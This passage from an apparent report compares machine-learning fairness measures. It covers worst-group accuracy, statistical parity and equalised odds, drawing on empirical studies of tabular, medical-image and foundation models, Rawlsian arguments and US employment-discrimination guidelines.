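| Diabetes | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Crime by community | 78.7 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 63.9 | 83.6 |
| COMPAS | 71.5 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| German credit | 75.0 | 78.9 | 73.7 | 84.2 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| Student grades | 72.1 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 63.2 | 73.9 |

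LightGBM, which has no fairness objective, had the highest or joint highest figure among all 17 on six of the eight data sets. The exceptions were Adult, where the reductions approach led, and COMPAS, where a method that penalises uneven losses reached 72.9%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text names different exceptions. LightGBM also had the most configurations, 12,544, and taking each method's best result favours the method with the most attempts. But it also led on the four largest data sets, where luck matters little.

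On five data sets, Group DRO did worse than the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its only clear gains, of 2.9 and 3.9 points, came on the two smallest data sets, whose test sets had only about 200 and 100 cases split among four groups.

The reductions approach matched or beat ordinary boosting's best worst-group accuracy on every data set, but this doesn't show that closing a gap leaves the worst group's accuracy intact. The approach had 1,000 configurations against 100 for ordinary boosting, and some of the 1,000 set the permitted gap so high that the constraint had no effect. The configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy may therefore have done little to close either gap. Threshold optimisation, which always adjusts the decisions, lowered the best worst-group accuracy on six of the eight data sets, by as much as 15 points.

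### What a correlation across models can show

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether configurations that score well on one metric score well on another. For each pair of metrics, they calculated the correlation for each kind of model on each data set. The median was 0.87 between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, and 0.79 between the parity gap and the odds gap. They report a "severe lack of correlation" for almost all pairs of metrics from different families, with patterns that varied between kinds of model.

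The paper gives coefficients only for metrics of the same family, so it has none for the pairings that matter most here, worst-group accuracy with the statistical parity gap and with the equalised odds gap. Its general finding suggests that a model's worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to either gap, but it doesn't show how weak the link is.

Both high correlations arise partly from arithmetic. Overall accuracy is an average that includes the worst group, and both gaps shrink when a model gives nearly everyone the same decision, which can happen when its settings are badly chosen. This helps explain how the two gaps can rise and fall together across a grid of settings even though exact parity and exact equalised odds conflict.

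The lender from the opening example shows why such a correlation doesn't reveal the effect of an intervention. In the first three rows below, the lender keeps its classifier but cancels a random share of the approvals. In the fourth, it collects better information on group B, which lets it give that group the same true and false positive rates as group A.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
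|---|---|---|---|
| All approvals cancelled | 40% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half cancelled | 63% | 15 points | 18.5 points |
| None cancelled | 81% | 30 points | 37 points |
| Better information on group B | 83% | 0 points | 21 points |

Across the first three models, higher worst-group accuracy goes with wider gaps, and the two gaps are perfectly correlated. But the better information raises worst-group accuracy and narrows both gaps, so the first three models alone are not enough to conclude that helping the worst group makes both gaps worse.

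A correlation describes the models in the grid and helps researchers decide whether one metric can stand in for another when choosing among them. To learn what group DRO or a gap penalty does, researchers have to compare models with and without it and keep everything else the same. A correlation near zero doesn't mean the intervention has no effect, because the gaps could widen as very poor models improve and narrow as good ones improve further.

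### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings to choose, usually by comparing models on validation data. In the four-model example, choosing by worst-group accuracy would have replaced the starting model with one with much wider gaps. Larger studies show several other ways the selection rule matters.

Researchers who work on robust training sometimes choose the configuration with the lowest conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among the examples with the highest losses. Gardner and colleagues found that choosing this configuration instead of the most accurate one significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for group DRO and one form of label-free DRO, but hardly changed it for tree ensembles.

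One likely reason is that CVaR favours models that make cautious predictions. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of people and gives the true label a probability of only 5% for the rest. Its average loss among the worst-predicted tenth is about 3.0. A model that gives everyone a probability of 50% is useless, but its loss is 0.69 on every example, so it has a much better CVaR. As described earlier, one method came close to this on law school records.

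The rule used to select models can also hide what a method does. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared methods for predicting whether an X-ray shows any disease, a collapsed lung or a fracture. Some methods add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for violating equalised odds. The researchers first chose every method's settings by worst-group AUC, and the penalised models selected this way hardly narrowed the gaps in true and false positive rates.

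They then plotted the results for every value of $\lambda$. With a large enough weight, all three penalties achieved equalised odds between racial and ethnic groups, but AUC fell sharply and the predicted probabilities became much less accurate. No value of $\lambda$ improved the results for any group, except by raising the true positive rate and the false positive rate together. The worst-group rule had therefore picked the models with the weakest penalties. Reporting only those models would have suggested that the penalties can't achieve equalised odds, when in fact they can, but with much worse predictions for everyone.

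Model selection can also help the worst group without a new training method. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared eleven methods on ten collections of medical images, including skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, and trained more than 7,000 models. They tried three rules for choosing the settings for ordinary training. The first takes the model with the best overall performance. The second finds the highest AUC that any model achieved for each group, then takes the model whose group AUCs come closest to those values. The third, the minimax Pareto rule, takes the Pareto-efficient model with the highest worst-group AUC.

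They tested the rules on 18 combinations of data set and protected attribute. Compared with choosing by overall performance, the minimax Pareto rule raised worst-group AUC in 14 combinations and narrowed the AUC gap between groups in 14, though not always the same ones. The increase in worst-group AUC was statistically significant, and overall AUC didn't fall significantly. On lung scans used to detect COVID-19, worst-group AUC by age rose from 57.0% to 65.0%, while overall AUC fell from 73.9% to 71.9%.

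The rule can select a worse model when there is little validation data. On a set of 384 retinal scans, it lowered worst-group AUC from 98.3% to 91.4% and widened the AUC gap from 0.7 points to 7.3. Only about 38 scans were available for validation, so the rule may have selected a model that happened to do well on those few.

Choosing models by worst-group performance can fail to help the worst group even when the data set is large. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the hospital records of 212,140 patients to predict outcomes including death in hospital. Choosing ordinary models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but didn't improve AUC for the worst group, and it made the predicted risks less accurate overall.

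### When the ranking reverses

For their main comparison, Zong and colleagues used the minimax Pareto rule to choose settings for every method, including ordinary training. They ranked the eleven methods on each combination of data set and attribute, then averaged each method's ranks. A rank of 1 is best, and a method no better or worse than the others would average 6. The table shows four of the methods.

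| Method | Average rank on worst-group AUC | Average rank on AUC gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 (1st of 11) | 6.41 (9th) |
| Ordinary training | 5.12 (4th) | 5.64 (joint 4th) |
| Group DRO | 5.69 (5th) | 5.20 (1st) |
| EnD | 8.19 (11th) | 5.35 (2nd) |

SWAD averages a network's parameters over many training steps, which tends to make the network more reliable on new data. It uses no group labels and ranked first on worst-group AUC, but ninth on the AUC gap between groups. EnD, which tries to remove information about the group from the network's internal features, ranked second on the gap but last on both worst-group and overall AUC, so its groups had similar but low AUCs.

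A hospital choosing by worst-group AUC would pick SWAD, whereas one that wanted the smallest AUC gap would pick group DRO. This is odd, because group DRO was designed to help the worst group. But its lead on the gap is slight, since all eleven methods had average ranks between 5.2 and 7.5. No method beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC. Chance alone can change a ranking this close. In Tomar's audit, models that differed only in their random seed often had different gaps.

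Like ARL on Adult, SWAD sometimes raised worst-group AUC while widening the gap between groups. On CT scans used to predict heart disease, it raised the worst age group's AUC from 58.4% to 61.6%, but the gap between age groups grew from 8.5 to 11.9 points.

The winner can also depend on where the model is used. Zong and colleagues tested models on X-rays and brain scans from a different source than the training data. SWAD still led on worst-group AUC, but Group DRO fell from first to tenth on the AUC gap and came last on worst-group AUC. This comparison covers only eight combinations of data and attribute, but it is a reason not to rely on a small lead measured on data from a single source.

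AUC determines neither the odds gap nor the parity gap, as the chest X-ray study shows. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary training, the model's AUC for predicting that an X-ray shows no disease did not differ significantly between Black and white patients. At a common threshold, however, the model predicted no disease for a larger share of Black patients than white patients, among both the healthy and the sick. Ranking models by AUC gap would make this model look fair by race, even though it missed disease more often in Black patients.

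Zhang and colleagues found that no method, including Group DRO, significantly outperformed balanced training on worst-group performance. Balanced training repeats examples from smaller groups so that every group supplies an equal share of the training data. It sometimes beat ordinary training, especially on AUC. ARL and a method that retrains on the first model's mistakes produced worse models with less accurate probabilities.

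Errors in the test labels can affect any of these rankings. The X-ray labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that the program had marked as showing no disease, and the program was right only 64.1% of the time. It made the most mistakes for patients over 80, the age group for which the models also performed worst. Some of that group's apparent disadvantage may come from wrong labels. If so, a method that raises the group's score could just be better at reproducing the program's mistakes.

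### Which group counts as worst off

In worst-group training, the choice of metric matters even before models are compared, because it determines which group the training tries to improve. Group DRO normally uses each group's average loss, which depends on how common the outcome is in that group as well as on how good the predictions are.

Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the same risk, equal to the group's actual death rate $p$. Its average loss is

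$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

In the hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 89. The formula gives a loss of 0.041 for the younger group and 0.170 for the older one. This model doesn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones in either group, so its AUC is 0.5 in both, but its loss makes it seem about four times worse for the older group.

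Their actual model also had higher losses, with few exceptions, in groups where more people died. Group DRO would therefore give the oldest patients extra weight and might neglect the youngest. However, the model ranked patients by risk equally badly in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73, and did better in the other four age groups.

Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this with two modified versions of group DRO. One subtracted the loss in the formula above from each group's loss before setting the weights, and the other set the weights by AUC. Neither solved the problem. When the groups were age bands, all versions of group DRO tended to perform worse than ordinary training, particularly for younger patients. The AUC-based version lowered performance the most, although it should have given the youngest patients more weight, and the version with the subtraction lowered it the least.

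The study covered five prediction tasks from three databases and compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, worst-group selection and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, ordinary training did best overall, for the worst group and within each group. Most of the exceptions concerned the accuracy of predicted risks. For example, balanced sampling cut the average error in Black patients' predicted risk of death from 0.0065 to 0.0030.

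This result fits Singh and colleagues' theorem that ordinary training is already best for every group if the model is flexible and can identify the groups. The inputs for the largest set of records included age, sex and race. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their large data sets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with simpler models or less data.

They didn't measure parity or odds gaps. But their results suggest that worst-group training often fails to help the worst group, so any accompanying change in the gaps needs another explanation.

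### A penalty that aims at both goals

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant to help the worst-served group and satisfy equalised odds at the same time. The tests used eye scans for glaucoma and chest X-rays for three conditions, and considered age, race and sex together.

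In each batch of training images, the method looks at patients who have the disease and finds the group with the lowest average predicted probability. This group probably has the lowest true positive rate. If $\ell_i$ is the model's raw score for patient $i$, the method adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of

$$\max\left(0,\ \log \sum_{i\ \text{healthy}} e^{\ell_i} \;+\; \log \sum_{i\ \text{ill, worst group}} e^{-\ell_i}\right)$$

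The first logarithm is close to the highest score among healthy patients, and the second is close to minus the lowest score among ill patients in the worst group. The penalty is positive when some of the group's ill patients score below, or only slightly above, some healthy ones. Suppose two healthy patients score −2 and −1, and the group's two ill patients score 0.5 and 2. The logarithms add up to about −0.99, so there is no penalty. If the first ill patient scores −1.5 instead, they add up to 0.84, and training will push that patient's score up or the healthy patients' scores down. A matching penalty does the reverse for healthy patients in the group with the highest average probability, which probably has the highest false positive rate.

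Neither penalty subtracts one group's rate from another's. Lowering the scores of ill patients in a better-served group doesn't directly reduce either penalty, so the method doesn't obviously encourage levelling down. Despite its name, the method is closer to training for the worst cell than to a gap penalty.

Kurian and colleagues measured violations of equalised odds by ratios instead of differences:

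$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

The lender in the report's opening example would score 0.42. If two groups have equal true positive rates but false positive rates of 1% and 2%, the score is 0.25, although the odds gap is one percentage point. The table averages this score over age, race and sex, and gives each method's change in AUC compared with ordinary training. "Adversarial" training uses a second network to hide group membership, as in Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult.

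| Training | Glaucoma: odds score | Glaucoma: change in AUC | X-rays: odds score | X-rays: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.354 | n/a | 0.254 | n/a |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

Ordinary training had the highest AUC on both data sets, and the new penalty had the best average odds score. However, adversarial training had a better odds score than the penalty for sex on the X-rays, and a method that reduces the information shared between features and group had a better one for age on the eye scans.

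Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, gave the result most relevant to this report's question. It improved the odds score by about a third on the X-rays, but by less than a tenth on the glaucoma scans, where the difference is within the reported error. Zhang and colleagues used X-rays from the same hospital database and found that group DRO gave the worst group no significant benefit. Both results can be true, because the odds score compares the groups' rates, while Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model served the worst group.

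Kurian and colleagues don't report accuracy or error rates for any group, so their results don't show whether the new penalty helped the worst-served patients. The small change in AUC makes a large loss for everyone unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss for some groups. They also chose the penalty's weight partly by its equalised-odds score on validation data, so they tuned the method for the measure on which it ranked first.

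### Foundation models for tabular data

Tree ensembles did best in the comparison by Gardner and colleagues, but newer models called tabular foundation models now compete with them. These are neural networks that developers train once on a very large number of data sets, many of them artificial. A lender can give such a model the labelled records of past customers and the record of a new applicant, and it predicts the applicant's label without further training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied several fairness methods to three of these models and found that TabPFN generally had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

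*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) compared TabPFN with older models on four data sets. In one test, the training records were a biased selection from the full data. These are the results on a data set called Bank:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 99% | 9 points | 15 points |
| TabPFN | 99% | 10 points | 18 points |
| Random forest | 97% | 8 points | 39 points |
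| Neural network | 97% | 11 points | 58 points |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 5 points | 33 points |

Fine-tuned TabPFN had the smallest odds gap, and logistic regression had the smallest parity gap. The others showed a similar split. One of the two versions of TabPFN had the smallest odds gap on two of the four data sets, but neither had the smallest parity gap on any. This fits the limits derived earlier, since a very accurate model's parity gap has to be close to the difference in base rates.

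Fine-tuned TabPFN's advantage on the odds gap also depended on the training data. With an unbiased selection of records, its odds gap on Bank was 45 points, slightly more than logistic regression's 43. A model with 99% accuracy can only have an odds gap that large if a group is small or a label is rare, so the gap may be based on few cases.

Newer benchmarks cover more models and tasks but don't necessarily measure performance on the worst group. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models on 120 tasks by overall accuracy, AUC, the parity gap, the odds gap and the gap in true positive rates. A model could score best on all five and still perform worse for one group than its rivals do. For medical images, *FairMedFM* (2024) provides tools for testing 20 foundation models on 17 data sets, with five fairness metrics for classification alone.

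The 120-task study compares its foundation model with random forests, XGBoost (another form of boosting) and other standard models at their default settings. Using default settings can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy. On the German credit data, Gardner and colleagues measured XGBoost's worst-group accuracy at 55% with default settings and 82% with the best settings they found. On census income, which has about 500,000 records, it was about 80% either way.

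## The case for and against each measure

When two measures rank models differently, a lender needs a reason to prefer one. The choice depends largely on which mistakes do harm and whether the labels are accurate.

### Worst-group accuracy and minimum standards

The main argument for a max-min goal is that making a better-served group worse off can narrow either gap but can never raise worst-group accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers who measure fairness only as a difference between groups have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default", in which only equality matters, regardless of how well people fare.

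Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can move some Black patients from low risk to high risk where the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. When further changes would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can still narrow the gap by moving uncertain white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more cancers undetected among white patients without helping any Black patients.

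Maximising accuracy under an equality constraint tends to change the most uncertain decisions first, because changing them adds the fewest expected mistakes. Refusing a loan applicant who has a 52% chance of repaying, or approving one with a 48% chance, adds only 0.04 expected mistakes. Approving one with a 30% chance adds 0.4. A lender who wants equal approval rates with the fewest mistakes will therefore refuse borderline applicants from group A before it approves people in group B who probably won't repay.

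Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to have at least a given selection rate, true positive rate or precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Lowering one group's rate does not help another group meet the minimum.

A minimum rate can conflict with worst-group accuracy, so this isn't quite an argument for that measure. Suppose the lender in the opening example must approve at least 80% of good borrowers in every group. It approves six more good borrowers in group B and, because its information is imperfect, ten more people who default. Group B's accuracy falls from 81% to 77%, and worst-group accuracy falls with it. But the odds gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, and the parity gap from 37 points to 21.

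The conflict arises because accuracy treats both kinds of mistake alike. Hoda Heidari and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, call this the fundamental ethical problem with equal accuracy, since it doesn't distinguish an employee whom a model overpays from one whom it underpays. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend comparing overall accuracy only where either mistake does the same harm to everyone, as when offering someone left-handed or right-handed scissors.

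A defender of max-min fairness can keep the goal but apply it to cells (combinations of group and true label) instead of whole groups. Setting a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate for every group guarantees a minimum accuracy in each cell, which also limits the odds gap. The case for minimum standards is therefore a stronger argument for worst-cell accuracy than for worst-group accuracy.

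Someone still has to choose the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues welcome this, since they think people should debate acceptable levels of harm openly instead of leaving them to mathematical convenience. A max-min goal avoids the choice but can be extreme. It would let group A's accuracy fall from 86% to 82% to raise group B's from 81% to 81.1%. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a compromise, which for $m$ groups with average losses $L_g$ minimises

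$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} e^{\lambda L_g}\right)$$

With losses of 0.4 and 0.6, this equals 0.505 when $\lambda = 1$, 0.543 when $\lambda = 10$ and 0.593 when $\lambda = 100$. As $\lambda$ increases, the result moves from near the average of the group losses to near the highest loss. The designer has to choose $\lambda$ instead of a minimum.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also leave large gaps between groups. In the opening example, the lender refuses 40% of group B's good borrowers and 10% of group A's, and a group B applicant might reasonably object even if no available model were more accurate for the group. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite philosophers who think inequality is bad because it stops people from living as equal citizens and makes the worst off servile and the better off arrogant. They mention stigma mainly as a reason against levelling down, as when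 Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them, but a persistent gap can also stigmatise people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college that has always overspent on men's sport may have to cut that budget because it can't afford to match it for women. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether those couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could deliberately make a model worse for a company's largest group of customers until the company improved it for everyone else. In each case, the justification is a goal beyond equal numbers, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that people who apply fairness methods rarely state one.

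### Equalised odds and who bears each mistake

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of patients but more often label sick patients as healthy in one group and healthy patients as sick in the other. Doctors would then undertreat the first group and overtreat the second. Equalised odds rules this out by requiring both groups to have the same rate of each error.

Equalised odds shares each burden equally among people with the same true label, but not necessarily between whole groups. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another have a condition, and 20% of the healthy patients in each group have unnecessary surgery. Then 10 in every 100 people in the first group have unnecessary surgery, compared with 16 in the second. A defender of equalised odds can correctly say that every healthy patient faces the same risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar choice of denominator for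 false convictions. The share of prisoners who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are in prison can give very different impressions of the harm.

Even a useless classifier, such as a coin toss, can satisfy equalised odds. No lender would knowingly deploy one, but a lender's interest in overall accuracy does little to protect a small group. In the experiments on face photographs, the methods that nearly closed the odds gap also lowered worst-group accuracy the most. A minimum accuracy for each cell would be a better safeguard.

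Equalising both error rates may also be unnecessary. In cancer screening, a missed case usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest comparing only true positive rates. They reserve equalised odds for decisions such as risky surgery, where operating on a healthy patient and failing to operate on a sick one both do harm, and the two harms are hard to compare.

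Worst-group accuracy and all these comparisons assume that the labels are right. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a health risk tool that US providers apply to about 200 million people a year. The tool used a patient's predicted health costs as a measure of illness. Black patients face more barriers to care and generally spend less on it, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. They made up 17.7% of the patients it selected for extra care, and would have made up 46.5% without this bias. A version that predicted costs equally well for everyone could have had high worst-group accuracy and a small odds gap, and still have underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting illness instead of cost would remedy this, but it requires a reliable record of who is ill.

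### Statistical parity and labels that record discrimination

Because statistical parity doesn't use labels, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend it where past data probably reflects prejudice and nobody agrees on the true answers, as can happen in hiring, lending and university admissions.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. The employer trains a model on ratings by past managers, who recognised all 50 good candidates in group A but only 30 in group B. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly selects all the good candidates in group A but only 60% of those in group B. Measured against those ratings, its worst-group accuracy is 100% and its odds gap is zero, so only the parity gap, at 20 points, indicates a problem.

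Statistical parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ, which is the usual objection to it. The objection fails in this example because the base rates differ only in the managers' ratings, so a classifier that matches those ratings perfectly also copies the managers' prejudice. But the parity gap would have been the same if 20 fewer people in group B had really been suited to the job. An employer therefore needs other evidence, such as how people perform after hiring, to tell whether a gap comes from biased labels or from a real difference between the applicants.

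Parity also doesn't specify whom to select. If the employer closes the gap by choosing 20 more people at random from the 70 whom the managers' ratings rejected in group B, it will find about 6 good candidates and 14 unsuitable ones. Judged by real ability, the true positive rate for the group rises from 60% to 71%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. Hardt and colleagues object to this kind of careless selection. Using a trial task instead might find more of the 20 good candidates the managers missed. Carey and Wu add that parity lets an employer trade one kind of mistake for the other, even when one does more harm.

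Refusing more people from group A would also close the parity gap, but without helping anyone in group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues show how to avoid this with a minimum selection rate. They trained models on the Adult dataset and raised the minimum in steps. The rate of positive predictions for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rates rose together. On the training data, this closed the parity gap without lowering the men's rate. The method usually sacrifices more accuracy than ordinary parity methods do to reach the same gap, because it changes decisions the model is more certain about. A version that lost less accuracy raised the women's rate only as far as an ordinary parity method would have and left the men's rate alone, so some of the gap remained.

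An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't do either, because a minimum selection rate doesn't create more jobs.

### Which measure can claim Rawls?

Max-min accuracy is only loosely connected to Rawls's theory of justice, despite being called "Rawlsian". Rawls ranked the difference principle last, after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and all three principles apply to a society's basic institutions. Accuracy is not one of the social and economic advantages that the difference principle governs, although a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or a loan.

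Rawls's principle gives priority to the people who have the least, but the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the least advantaged. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset, accuracy was lower for men than for women. Training for the worst group would therefore give men priority, although they are almost three times as likely as women to have a high income in that data.

Rigobon acknowledges that minimising the highest loss simplifies Rawls. It assumes that society already guarantees basic liberties and equal opportunity. Rawls also asked which principles people would choose if they knew nothing about their own place in society, but someone in a data set of applicants for high-interest loans already knows something about theirs. Rigobon adds that minimising the highest group loss is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, because each group's loss is an average,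 so lower loss for one member can offset higher loss for another. Rigobon's own method focuses on the worst-off individual instead, but a single mislabelled example can then dominate training.

Supporters of equalised odds can appeal to a different part of Rawls. Heidari and colleagues derive it from fair equality of opportunity, which they take to mean that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects. Their derivation starts by dividing a person's characteristics into those for which society may hold the person accountable and those, such as race, that are irrelevant. Each person deserves a benefit $d$, which must not depend on the irrelevant characteristics or on the model. The model's decision gives the person an actual benefit $a$, and the difference is the person's advantage:

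$$u = a - d$$

Equality of opportunity then requires that people who deserve the same benefit have the same distribution of advantages, whatever their group. For every $d$ and every level $t$,

$$\Pr(u \le t \mid \text{group A}, d) = \Pr(u \le t \mid \text{group B}, d)$$

Heidari and colleagues reach equalised odds by adding two premises. A positive decision is worth 1 and a negative one 0, and people deserve the value of their true label. A good borrower then has an advantage of 0 with a loan and −1 without one, while a defaulter has an advantage of 1 with a loan and 0 without one. Good borrowers in both groups have the same distribution of advantages only if the lender refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group, so the true positive rates must be equal. The same reasoning for defaulters gives equal false positive rates. In the opening example, 10% of group A's good borrowers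 have an advantage of −1, compared with 40% of group B's, so the condition fails.

Other premises turn the same definition into other measures:

| What people deserve | What counts as the benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Their true label | A positive decision | Equalised odds |
| The same for everyone | A positive decision | Statistical parity |
| The same for everyone | Whether the decision is wrong | Equal accuracy |

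(In the last row, the formula counts an error as a benefit, but this makes no difference when the aim is only to equalise errors.)

The derivation shows what someone has to believe to defend equalised odds on these grounds, not that Rawls favours the measure. The most important premise is that the true label measures what a person deserves. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice, and want people to examine this premise before they use equalised odds.

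Small changes in the premises can change which measure they support. To illustrate statistical parity, Heidari and colleagues imagine an invasive medical examination that is good for sick patients and bad for healthy ones, and assume that all patients deserve the same. But if the examination has those effects, a patient benefits exactly when the decision is correct, so the definition leads to equal accuracy rather than statistical parity.

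They also note that some philosophers would replace equal advantages with a max-min distribution, which permits inequality if it makes the worst-off better off. That rule doesn't lead to worst-group accuracy either. If every loan counts as a benefit to the person who gets it, the lender can do best for the worst-off by approving everyone, including people who will default. To avoid that result, the premises would have to include the harm default does to the borrower, or a limit on the number of loans.

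A more basic doubt is whether Rawls's principle can be used to judge decisions of this kind. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) explains that the principle concerns people's chances to develop qualifications from childhood onward, and that researchers have reinterpreted it as a rule for comparing candidates. If bad schools left someone with a low income and a poor chance of repaying a loan, equalised odds takes that poor chance as given.

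Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that comes from circumstances beyond a person's control, and would adjust for it. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian rule, Alice has the same prospects as Bob because they have the same education, while under the luck egalitarian rule she has the same prospects as Ben because each has the most education among applicants of their sex. An employer who hired the same share of each sex, starting with the most educated, would satisfy statistical parity.

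Both Rawlsian readings depart so far from Rawls's theory that invoking him is a poor reason to choose either measure. If both were sound, equalised odds would take priority over worst-group accuracy, because Rawls ranks equality of opportunity above the difference principle.

### What US employment law compares

The four-fifths guideline on selection rates is the test in US employment law that most resembles statistical parity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group, and applies to hiring and other employment decisions, not to loans. It doesn't compare accuracy or error rates. It also permits levelling down. An employer with the same selection rates as the lender in the opening example could pass by cutting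 group A's rate from 62% to 31%, without selecting any more people from group B.

Failing the test doesn't by itself make a practice illegal. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional procedure. Workers first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the workers could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The employer's answer could depend partly on how well a hiring model predicts job performance and on the quality of the model's labels.

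The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, discussed how this approach may apply to AI hiring tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By late 2026, the EEOC was trying to withdraw the four-fifths guideline.

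The guideline is part of a set in place since 1978, according to the law firm Seyfarth. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected to take final action on rescinding the set's interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December.

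Withdrawing the four-fifths guideline wouldn't change the Civil Rights Act itself. The EEOC acknowledges that the Act's employment section lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guideline was never binding law. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. The EEOC's plan leaves other agencies free to keep using the guidelines, and the Labor Department's copy, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the federal code in June 2026.
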